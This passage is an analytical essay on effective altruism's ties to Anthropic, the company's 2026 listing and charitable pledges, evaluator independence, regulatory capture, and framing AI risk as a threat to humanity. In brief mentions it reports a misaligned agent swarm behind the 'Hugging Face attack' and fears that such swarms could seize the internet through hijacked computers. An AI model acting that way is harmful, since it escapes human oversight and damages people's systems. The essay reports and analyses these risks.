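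Several senior people at Anthropic have publicly shown sympathy for effective altruism. Co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's 10 per cent pledge, as has the philosopher Amanda Askell, who was once married to MacAskill. Ben Mann, another co-founder, published a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

Dario Amodei nevertheless says he is not part of the effective altruism movement, according to The Standard. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. They may well mean this, since a person can give to effective charities, or marry the founder of one, without joining a movement. But they would have a reason to say it even if it weren't true, because many people in the Trump administration blame effective altruism for exaggerated fears about AI, and Anthropic needs good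 relations with the government.

### The allegation about METR

In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding gave it a conflict of interest when it assessed Anthropic's models. In a post on X that drew nearly five million views, he claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. On this account, favourable safety reviews would raise the value of shares that help pay the reviewers. Bass also alleged that the same money paid for alarming journalism about AI, and he called for Congress to investigate. Protos reported the allegation but did not check whether it was true.

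Moskovitz answered that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that they had not literally gone to Coefficient. According to its published policy on conflicts, METR has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company, and it aims for broad and independent funding. It refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for testing. It had announced $71 million of new funding commitments over the previous six months.

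The claim remains unverified. The stake exists, and Anthropic did agree that month to give METR eight weeks of access to its employees and internal transcripts. But establishing the financial link Bass describes would require tracing money from the stake to METR, and Protos cites no record of such a payment. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't help, because it groups private investments under general headings and never names Anthropic. Even a payment would not prove that METR had softened a review.

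### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all options and similar rights, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The listing made some earlier charitable pledges worth very large sums, at least on paper.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest pledge, to give away 80 per cent of their equity, though it is not legally binding. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings from the prospectus, which total about 1.70 billion shares, or roughly 243 million each. Eighty per cent of that is 1.36 billion shares, worth $113 billion at the listing price. Pollard gives a similar figure of $112 billion. Each co-founder would keep about $4 billion. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic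 at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion.

Anthropic has also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, explains that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Unlike an American private foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says the trade-off is that the company keeps control of the decisions and transparency is voluntary.

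Control of the fund therefore depends on who controls Anthropic. The co-founders' separate company, Founder LLC, holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the co-founders' votes decide the remaining seats. The fund's shares carry no vote while it holds them.

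Employees can also pledge shares to charities of their choice. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half of the employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). thezvi reads the prospectus as giving employees special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged, and concludes that employees and the co-founders could together overrule the Trust.

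Very little of this money has been spent. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying how AI affects workers, which UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* describes as the fund's first commitment, but this doesn't mean the money has been paid out. The company says the fund might make direct payments to people but has not yet given details. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco around the time of the listing, but that money didn't come from the fund.

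### How the estimates reach $156 billion

The $156 billion figure comes from the technology news site TechCrunch, and UA.News relays the calculation. It adds three parts, all valued at about $95 a share, which is above the listing price. The fund's stake of nearly 850 million shares is worth about $80 billion, employees may have pledged about $23 billion, and Anthropic's matching shares add about $53 billion. According to the prospectus, Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September.

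TechCrunch estimates the employees' pledges at $23 billion, which implies about 242 million shares. The company's contribution is 2.3 times as large, which is plausible if it matches some shares three-for-one and others one-for-one. If those are the only two rates, about 65 per cent of the pledged shares qualify for the higher one.

The table shows the estimate at four prices: half the listing price, the listing price, TechCrunch's price, and $124.50 (50 per cent above the listing price). The co-founders' pledge appears separately because the $156 billion figure does not include it. Values are in billions of dollars.

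| Part | What has happened so far | Shares (millions) | At $41.50 | At $83 | At $95 | At $124.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | Committed to a fund that Anthropic owns | 850 | 35 | 71 | 81 | 106 |
| Employees' donations | Pledged | 242 | 10 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Company matching | Reserved | 558 | 23 | 46 | 53 | 69 |
| Total of these three | | 1,650 | 68 | 137 | 157 | 205 |
| Co-founders' donations | Pledged, not binding | 1,361 | 56 | 113 | 129 | 169 |

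At a share price of $95, the total is $157 billion rather than $156 billion because the fund has slightly fewer than 850 million shares. Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.65 billion to the combined value of the three parts. Above roughly $124.50, the total should jump because the fund can then receive another 2 percentage points of Anthropic's shares, or about 340 million more shares worth some $42 billion.

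Pollard's estimate of $112 billion for the co-founders uses a price of $83 and TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion uses $95, so their sum of $268 billion isn't correct at either price. The combined figure is about $250 billion at $83 and $286 billion at $95. Similarly, the October report in The New Indian Express put the fund at around $100 billion because it assumed a valuation of $2 trillion.

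Anthropic says that roughly a fifth of its shares, including those its co-founders have pledged, will go to the public good. The shares in the table come to about 18 per cent of the company, or less than 10 per cent without the co-founders' pledge.

These totals also assume that everyone keeps their promises. Anthropic adds shares only when an employee gives some, so if a tenth of the pledged shares never arrived, charities would lose about $2.3 billion from employees and, at the average matching rate, another $5.3 billion from the company. Charities also couldn't count on selling at today's price, because the pledged, reserved and committed shares number about 3 billion, three times as many as Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the listing.

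Even so, a small part of the money would greatly increase funding for AI safety. Spending 1 per cent of the $156 billion each year would amount to about $1.6 billion, more than Coefficient gave to all its causes in 2025.

### When the shares can be given, and to whom

Most of the shares can't be transferred yet. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for some months after a listing, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Anthropic is lifting its restrictions in stages. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the schedule in the prospectus allows employees and certain other holders, but not the co-founders, to transfer up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes by about mid-May, after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier.

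Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The prospectus warns that each release could lower the share price, which would reduce the value of every unpaid pledge.

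Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into an account at such a fund, receives the tax deduction immediately, and recommends later which charities should get the money. Gifts that employees make in spring 2027 could therefore count as donations years before they reach a working charity.

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's new safety policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a nonprofit that holds no Anthropic shares could still depend on donations from people who do.

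## Do the ties strengthen corporate power?

Shared donors, marriages and pledged shares don't establish premise 4, that work on AI catastrophe strengthens frontier AI companies. The work might strengthen them by giving them moral legitimacy, supplying talent, producing research that makes their products easier to sell, making critics reluctant to offend a donor, or winning rules that burden smaller rivals.

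### Reputation

In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green (2021) uses "ethics-washing" to mean a company's use of ethical language to defuse criticism and resist regulation without behaving better. He had in mind the principles and advisory boards that technology companies announced after scandals over disinformation and biased algorithms. He lists OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded in 2015 to reduce the existential threat from AI, among the industry's efforts. To prove ethics-washing, a critic would have to show that a company used the language to gain customers, recruits or lighter regulation without changing its practices.

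Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make a related charge in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* They argue that a chief executive who says his product could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is, and that the danger then justifies spending more on safer systems, which his company will build. They add that talk of rogue agents shifts blame, so that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security failures passed for unpredictable quirks of the technology instead of ordinary corporate failings. Their evidence that companies promote alarm is largely a list of headlines, which shows that such warnings are common but not that they raise sales or share prices.

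On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second of two essays calling for AI development to slow down. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors may have liked the responsible image or concluded that the proposed slowdown was too small to cost much.

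The same image has hurt Anthropic in Washington. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and President Trump, White House officials advised against it. One of the officials said this was because "Dario's a little too weird".

### Recruits and products

The evidence on talent is better. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. A reputation for safety therefore helps Anthropic hire. The industry gains less, since an engineer who leaves Google for Anthropic weakens one frontier company while strengthening another. The industry gains only from people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI companies, and only if their work makes the companies more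 capable or more profitable. Counting those people would require asking recruits what they would have done instead.

Safety research can also improve products, because customers want a system that does what they ask. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. They meant it as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT. Amodei acknowledged in a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood excerpts, that learning to steer models has "some commercial benefits". But he thought the race between companies would make it harder to focus on the danger of systems acting on their own, and that only legislation could solve this. Other safety research has less commercial value. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company has a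 reason to delay selling it.

### Critics who depend on the company

Reluctance to criticise a donor is hard to detect because unpublished criticism leaves no public record. A researcher could compare what funded and unfunded groups write about the same company, or find an early draft whose criticism was later softened. Critics have mostly pointed to the funding itself rather than to evidence of this kind.

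There is better evidence that companies try to control their reviewers. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then conceded some control, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

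Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if it is unpaid. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

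Dependence has not silenced everyone. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication of assessments. The blogger thezvi, who shares Amodei's fears about AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. But neither example shows what a more dependent critic might be holding back.

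### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the industry it is meant to restrain. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new long-distance airlines in 40 years. The column predicts that compulsory audits would similarly hinder new AI companies, because audits cost much the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with $50 billion, but half from a start-up with $10 million. From the left, Luccioni and LaCroix also warn that licences, computing-power thresholds and costly paperwork may favour established laboratories, depending on how they are designed.

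Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so a small start-up wouldn't have to pay for the audit unless it became a frontier company. Large rivals have more to fear, and Townhall considers Meta the most exposed because it releases models that anyone can download. But Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily afford an auditor, so the law would hurt it only if regulators objected to the open release itself.

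A speed limit could protect the leading companies more than an audit would. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Townhall puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If every developer has to wait 90 days after reaching a given level of capability, the gap stays at four months. If only the leading developer has to wait, the gap shrinks to about one month. The rule's effect on competition therefore depends on how legislators define "much more capable". A critic would need evidence that such a law had caused developers to close or sell themselves, and had not made the public safer, to show that it had led to capture.

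### If safety-minded people had stayed away

Amodei argues that Anthropic's existence makes AI less dangerous through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes a safety technique or adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. When a recruit turns down other companies, Amodei asks her to tell them which practice made her choose Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

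AI companies have copied one another's safety commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Within a day of Amodei proposing access for independent evaluators, Altman promised in September 2026 to let them into OpenAI. But companies may also follow a leader that weakens its commitments.

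Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. thezvi uses this concession to argue that if Anthropic could improve industry practice from second place, the safety benefits don't justify trying to be first. thezvi also believes that even the best current practice is inadequate, in which case getting rivals to match it doesn't make up for encouraging them to race.

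Whether the bargain was bad depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can know for certain. Amodei says that a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, which suggests that others would have taken Anthropic's place. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. People worried about dangerous AI helped to found both. Without them, Google might have had the field largely to itself and moved more slowly, or another investor might have paid for an equally fast competitor with no interest in safety.

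Safety-minded people could also have joined an existing laboratory instead of founding a company or staying away. That would have added an employee to the laboratory rather than a new competitor to the industry. But a researcher who joins may have little influence. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had about as much formal power as insiders can have, and he was back in five days.

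The record supports premise 4 for Anthropic, which has gained staff and probably better products from its concern about catastrophe. It doesn't show that the industry is stronger overall, or that any added strength outweighs the safer practices.

### Telling capture from independence

A company can gain power from safety work even if it sincerely cares about safety. Its motives matter because they help predict what it will do when safety costs money. The table shows what to expect if Anthropic's safety work mainly serves its business, and what to expect if the work is largely independent of it.

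| Conduct | If it mainly serves the business | If it is independent of the business |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | The company drops them when they become expensive | It keeps them at some cost, and seeks laws where it can't act alone |
| Laws | It backs rules that hurt rivals more than itself | It also backs rules that expose it to lawsuits or block its own models |
| Outside evaluators | It controls what they publish | It accepts criticism that it can't suppress |

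In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which either commercial or safety motives could explain. The promise was becoming expensive, so a company concerned mainly with business would have dropped it. A company that cared only about safety might also have done so if it believed that less careful rivals would overtake it during a pause.

An earlier change to Anthropic's safety policy is harder to excuse. In 2023 the company said it would define the fourth of its AI safety levels, which set increasingly strict safeguards, before any model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had set general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests for warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. Fear of rivals explains this change less well, because a company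 can write a definition without pausing its training.

Anthropic's position on legislation counts more in its favour. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", including government power to block dangerous models. Townhall complained in September that he had said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. In a November essay he wrote that new regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. He also opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want that ban and a legal shield. However, Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, which is cheaper for companies than paying for all the harm they cause. A company also risks little by supporting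 a law until one is about to pass.

Other lobbying is ambiguous. Anthropic has pressed for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, thinks the federal restrictions it favours could handicap its competitors. Those restrictions could also keep powerful AI from an authoritarian government. thezvi worries about how Anthropic complies with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The company wrote a framework for the law separate from its own safety policy, and he takes this as proof that it will prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

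The industry also funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, the month it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Anthropic was buying political influence, as its rivals were, but to help elect people who might regulate it.

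### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei didn't propose halting training. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

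Critics can read that phrase as an admission of self-interest, since a slowdown in which the leaders give up nothing keeps them ahead. But a sincere advocate would also say it to persuade competitors who refuse to lose ground. The essay appeared about two months before Anthropic's listing, and Alberto notes that some readers dismissed it as marketing while others thought it fell far short of what was needed.

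The commitments that followed are equally hard to interpret. In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. That is less than a quarter of the shorter period Amodei wants in law. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

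A company might choose a short wait because it wanted credit for restraint while giving up little, or because it couldn't sustain a long one unless its rivals had to wait too. The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice if the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, but outsiders can't check that. A vote in Congress on a compulsory 60-day wait would better test Anthropic's intentions, particularly if a rival had just overtaken the company.

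### The attack from the right

The Trump administration and its allies accuse effective altruists of running an alarmist campaign against the AI industry. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects remarks in which David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, develops this charge. In May 2025 he accepted that mass unemployment and loss of control were legitimate worries, but said people were exaggerating them without evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was calling a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicting that its delays would let China win.

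In September 2026 he told CBS News that Amodei should set out a way to keep Anthropic's models safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The same month, a memo circulating in the White House said that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House. Trump himself called warnings of AI catastrophe a hoax, and official Defense Department accounts posted a slogan rejecting effective altruism in favour of Americanism, according to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía*.

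Sacks accuses the campaign of damaging American AI and of serving Anthropic. Both accusations could be true if new rules hurt Anthropic less than its rivals, though a queue for government approval would delay Anthropic's models too.

The evidence for a coordinated campaign is mixed. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives". According to Townhall, the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, is the fund's main donor. This suggests that a well-funded network helped the warning spread, but a departing employee's public accusation of recklessness would be an odd way to promote a company weeks before its listing. Sacks has interests of his own. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from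 the left-leaning watchdog Revolving Door Project, says that he has extensive AI investments and has steered federal policy to the industry's benefit.

The left and the right could both be correct that a few rich donors have unusual influence over the debate about AI, that some of these donors have a stake in Anthropic, and that badly designed rules would protect the largest companies. They also agree that companies should be accountable for what they build. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," Sacks told CBS, a stricter standard than Amodei's. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly want ordinary corporate responsibility to apply when an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers.

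The two sides can't both be right about the overall effect on the industry. If fear of catastrophe mainly attracts investment and gives AI companies authority, as the left says, it isn't also crippling them. Industry leaders are divided too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have been promoting a more hopeful message to counter public hostility to AI, which they would hardly need to do if alarm were good for everyone's business. Both charges could be partly true of different people, since a frontier company may profit from its own warnings while activists demanding a halt threaten every company. The remedies still conflict, because Sacks wants to prevent capture by keeping government out of the way, which would leave the companies with the power the left wants to take from them.

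## Speaking of humanity as a single subject

People who warn of AI catastrophe usually call it a threat to humanity as a whole, without dividing people by class, country or power. Critics on the left object to this species-level framing because humanity includes both the owners of AI companies and the workers those companies hope to replace. They say it leads to depoliticization, which means presenting a question about conflicting interests as one that experts can settle for everybody. If they are right, this helps explain premise 3 of the systemic change objection, because someone who thinks all of humanity faces the same technical problem has little reason to ask who owns the laboratories.

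### Who appears in the warnings

*Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and severely limit its potential. Intelligent life is the only victim in this definition, which doesn't specify who causes the harm.

The best-known public warning also leaves out particular people and organizations. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence that hundreds of prominent people signed, including the chief executives of the three leading AI companies. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes the sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention AI companies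 or specify what any of them should do.

An open letter published two months earlier asked, "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" Here "we" can only mean the few companies that might develop such minds, while "us" means everyone. But the letter also called on AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, so its readers knew who had to act.

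Crary describes longtermists as placing humanity at a crossroads, where it may either destroy itself or reach a glorious future. This image likens humanity to a single traveller with one set of interests, but humanity's eight billion members disagree about which future they want.

Someone who hears that AI threatens humanity might take this to mean that everyone is in danger, that everyone is responsible for the danger, or that everyone has the same interest in the remedy. The first can be true even if the other two are false.

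Nuclear war is the clearest example. A large exchange could put enough soot into the atmosphere to ruin harvests far from any target, so a farmer in Kenya has good reason to fear it. She isn't responsible for the danger, since nine states own all the weapons. Those states and the many others without weapons would all like to avoid a nuclear war, but they disagree about who should disarm and when. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their arsenals for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members agreed not to acquire any. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

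### The quarrel over climate change

Scholars of climate change had much the same argument years earlier. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty began it in 2009 with an essay that Eurozine republished as *The climate of history*. He argued that historians should think of people as a species as well as members of classes and nations. By burning fossil fuels, humans had become a geological force, able to change the planet's atmosphere. The history of capitalism helps explain how this happened. But Chakrabarty thought that to understand why it is dangerous, historians also need to know what conditions human life depends on, and those are the same under capitalism and socialism. He added that socialist countries' use of fossil fuels had been no different in principle.

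Chakrabarty anticipated the objection that speaking of "mankind" includes poor people who emit very little, when the blame belongs to rich countries and to the rich in poorer ones. He answered that he wasn't blaming human nature, since nothing about the species made the crisis inevitable and people had stumbled into it through industrial civilisation.

Malm and Hornborg (2014) argue in *The geology of mankind?* that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They think that treating the species as the cause is both bad analysis and "inimical to action". If climate change goes back to an evolved ability to handle fire, there is nobody to campaign against.

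Chakrabarty had also written that in this crisis, unlike the crises of capitalism, there are "no lifeboats for the rich". Malm, Hornborg and others replied that the rich do have lifeboats. Jessica Barnes pointed out that a wildfire does less harm to a household with insurance and a car to escape in. In *Whose Anthropocene?*, Chakrabarty (2016) answered that unchecked climate change would affect everyone, though not in the same way. A collapse in population would hurt the poor most, but it would also deprive capitalism of its cheap labour. He also asked why rich countries, "never known for their altruism", would do anything about the problem if the rich could buy their way out.

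That is a good argument for the exposure claim, and it gives rich people a selfish reason to want some remedy, but not a reason to want the same remedy as everyone else. Chakrabarty lists several proposed remedies, including a switch to renewable energy with the economy otherwise unchanged, an end to capitalism, a smaller economy, and roughly equal living standards worldwide. He also describes the dispute over whether China and India should have a greater right to pollute while richer countries make deep cuts. An oil company and the residents of a flooded village might both prefer a stable climate and still disagree on all these questions. Chakrabarty recognizes this and recommends vigilance against "universals" that hide particular interests.

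The geographer Erik Swyngedouw was more concerned with how apocalyptic language affects politics. In *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), he argued that it presents all of humanity as the victim and carbon dioxide as the enemy. Earlier radical movements had relied on a particular group, such as workers or women, to bring about change. With everyone supposedly united against a gas, governments, companies and experts could agree to manage it through markets and technology. They might argue about methods, but not about whether to keep the economic system that produced it.

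His argument applies easily to AI, with a rogue machine replacing the gas. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that people treat many different products as one independent agent called "AI", and so overlook the people and companies that make and sell them. They think protesters make the same mistake as executives. For example, some placards at anti-AI demonstrations show killer robots, which makes the technology look more powerful and draws attention away from its owners.

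### Whether everyone is in the same position with AI

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so insurance and a car would not help the rich. According to Émile Torres's Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman has reported that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires own some form of "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker. A bunker might get its owner through a riot or a pandemic, but it would be much less use against an AI system that could outthink everyone and was trying to take the planet's resources.

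But existential risk also includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and some people could benefit greatly from that. If a small group used obedient AI to set up a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, this would count as an existential catastrophe, but the dictators would be safe. The exposure claim is therefore true of extinction but not of every existential catastrophe. Chakrabarty's argument about cheap labour doesn't apply to this case either, because rulers with enough capable machines wouldn't need anyone else's labour.

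A disaster can also kill a great many people without threatening the species. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity could recover would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Bostrom was describing the perspective of humanity as a whole, and he acknowledged elsewhere that such events are tragic for those they strike. But nobody has that perspective, and the victims would see the disaster differently. Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022) reports that Peter Singer, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, worried that viewing present problems in terms of risk to the species "can shrink those problems to almost nothing".

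The responsibility claim is much weaker for AI than for climate change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, even if some burn far more than others. According to Just Security's *Introduction to Symposium Governing Artificial Intelligence*, only a small group of countries and corporations controls the hardware, data and infrastructure needed to train advanced models, and the same group dominates the debate about how to govern them. People who pay for chatbots, or whose pension funds own shares in AI companies, contribute a little to the race but don't decide when to release a model.

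The common-interest claim is the hardest to judge, because it is partly true. Everyone who wants to live has an interest in avoiding extinction. But people can share that interest and still disagree about how much risk to accept, because they would gain different amounts from taking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, the company's founder becomes $10 billion richer and a translator loses her job. He might think the release is worth the risk while she wants the government to ban it. Better alignment research would help them both by lowering the risk, but it wouldn't settle how low the risk has to be or who should decide.

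Loi and colleagues see a similar imbalance in the companies' finances. If AI remains controllable, the companies keep their profits. If it doesn't, everyone dies and profits no longer matter. They conclude that longtermists have conveniently chosen a risk that doesn't threaten anyone's business. This overlooks that people who fear extinction sometimes ask for a compulsory pause in training, which would cost the companies money long before any catastrophe.

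Some remedies create new conflicts. In 2019 Bostrom argued that if a technology made mass destruction easy enough, protecting civilisation might require much more preventive policing and global surveillance. Even if this made everyone safer, it would still matter who watched whom. In *Dreaming in millennia* (2026), Wenzlhuemer cites this proposal as evidence that longtermists will override present liberties for the sake of the future. He also describes a 2025 paper in which the political philosopher Alex McLaughlin argues that longtermism is presented as above political divisions but rests on controversial politics. According to Wenzlhuemer, longtermists invoke political authority when it serves their agenda and treat democratic argument as an obstacle.

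Longtermists do recognise one large conflict of interest, between people alive now and people who will live later. Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people, unlike most other groups, can't advance their interests by taking part in politics or markets. But unlike warehouse workers, future people also can't object when someone misrepresents them, so anyone can claim to speak for them, including the head of an AI company.

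### Lazar and Nelson on who defines safety

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked in the title of a 2023 article in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar summarises their answer in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. They argue that safety researchers should look beyond technical fixes and take a "sociotechnical" approach, studying an AI system together with the companies, laws and people around it. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes a passage in which they write that when nobody restrains advanced technology, people use it "to pursue power and profit", harming rights, justice and democracy. They want safety to include protecting all three.

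Suppose an employer uses AI to find out which workers are trying to start a union. The system does what the employer wants, so it is aligned with its user, but the employer and the workers would disagree about whether it is safe. An article on the progressive news site Common Dreams asks "aligned with whom?", since a system that perfectly obeyed a dictator could be terrible for everyone else. The article also accepts that nobody can yet be sure powerful systems will follow human intentions, and it raises concerns about both loss of control and corporate power.

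Others wanted to keep the meaning of "safety" narrow. Albergotti reports that an attendee at a March 2024 meeting of White House advisers worried about lumping "inherently political" matters such as content moderation with "non-political" ones such as bioweapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about human extinction from AI for many years, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making sure banks' AI systems grant loans fairly. Albergotti agreed, and compared AI safety to the US workplace safety agency. He thought the agency would do its job badly if it also had to cut carbon emissions and retrain people who had lost their jobs.

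He is right that an inspector looking for bioweapon risks needs different skills from one looking for unfair loans, and separate agencies may make sense. But bioweapons are still a political subject, because a government has to decide which companies to inspect, whether to let them release models that anyone can download, and who pays for the inspections. Employers and unions have likewise fought for decades over the workplace safety agency's rules.

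The sociotechnical approach doesn't automatically give more people a say. In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. The university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes in its account that community advocacy groups are missing from much AI safety work. But Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting's own participants as coming from industry and academia. Including experts from more disciplines may improve the advice, but it still leaves experts deciding for everybody.

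### Movements that spoke for the species

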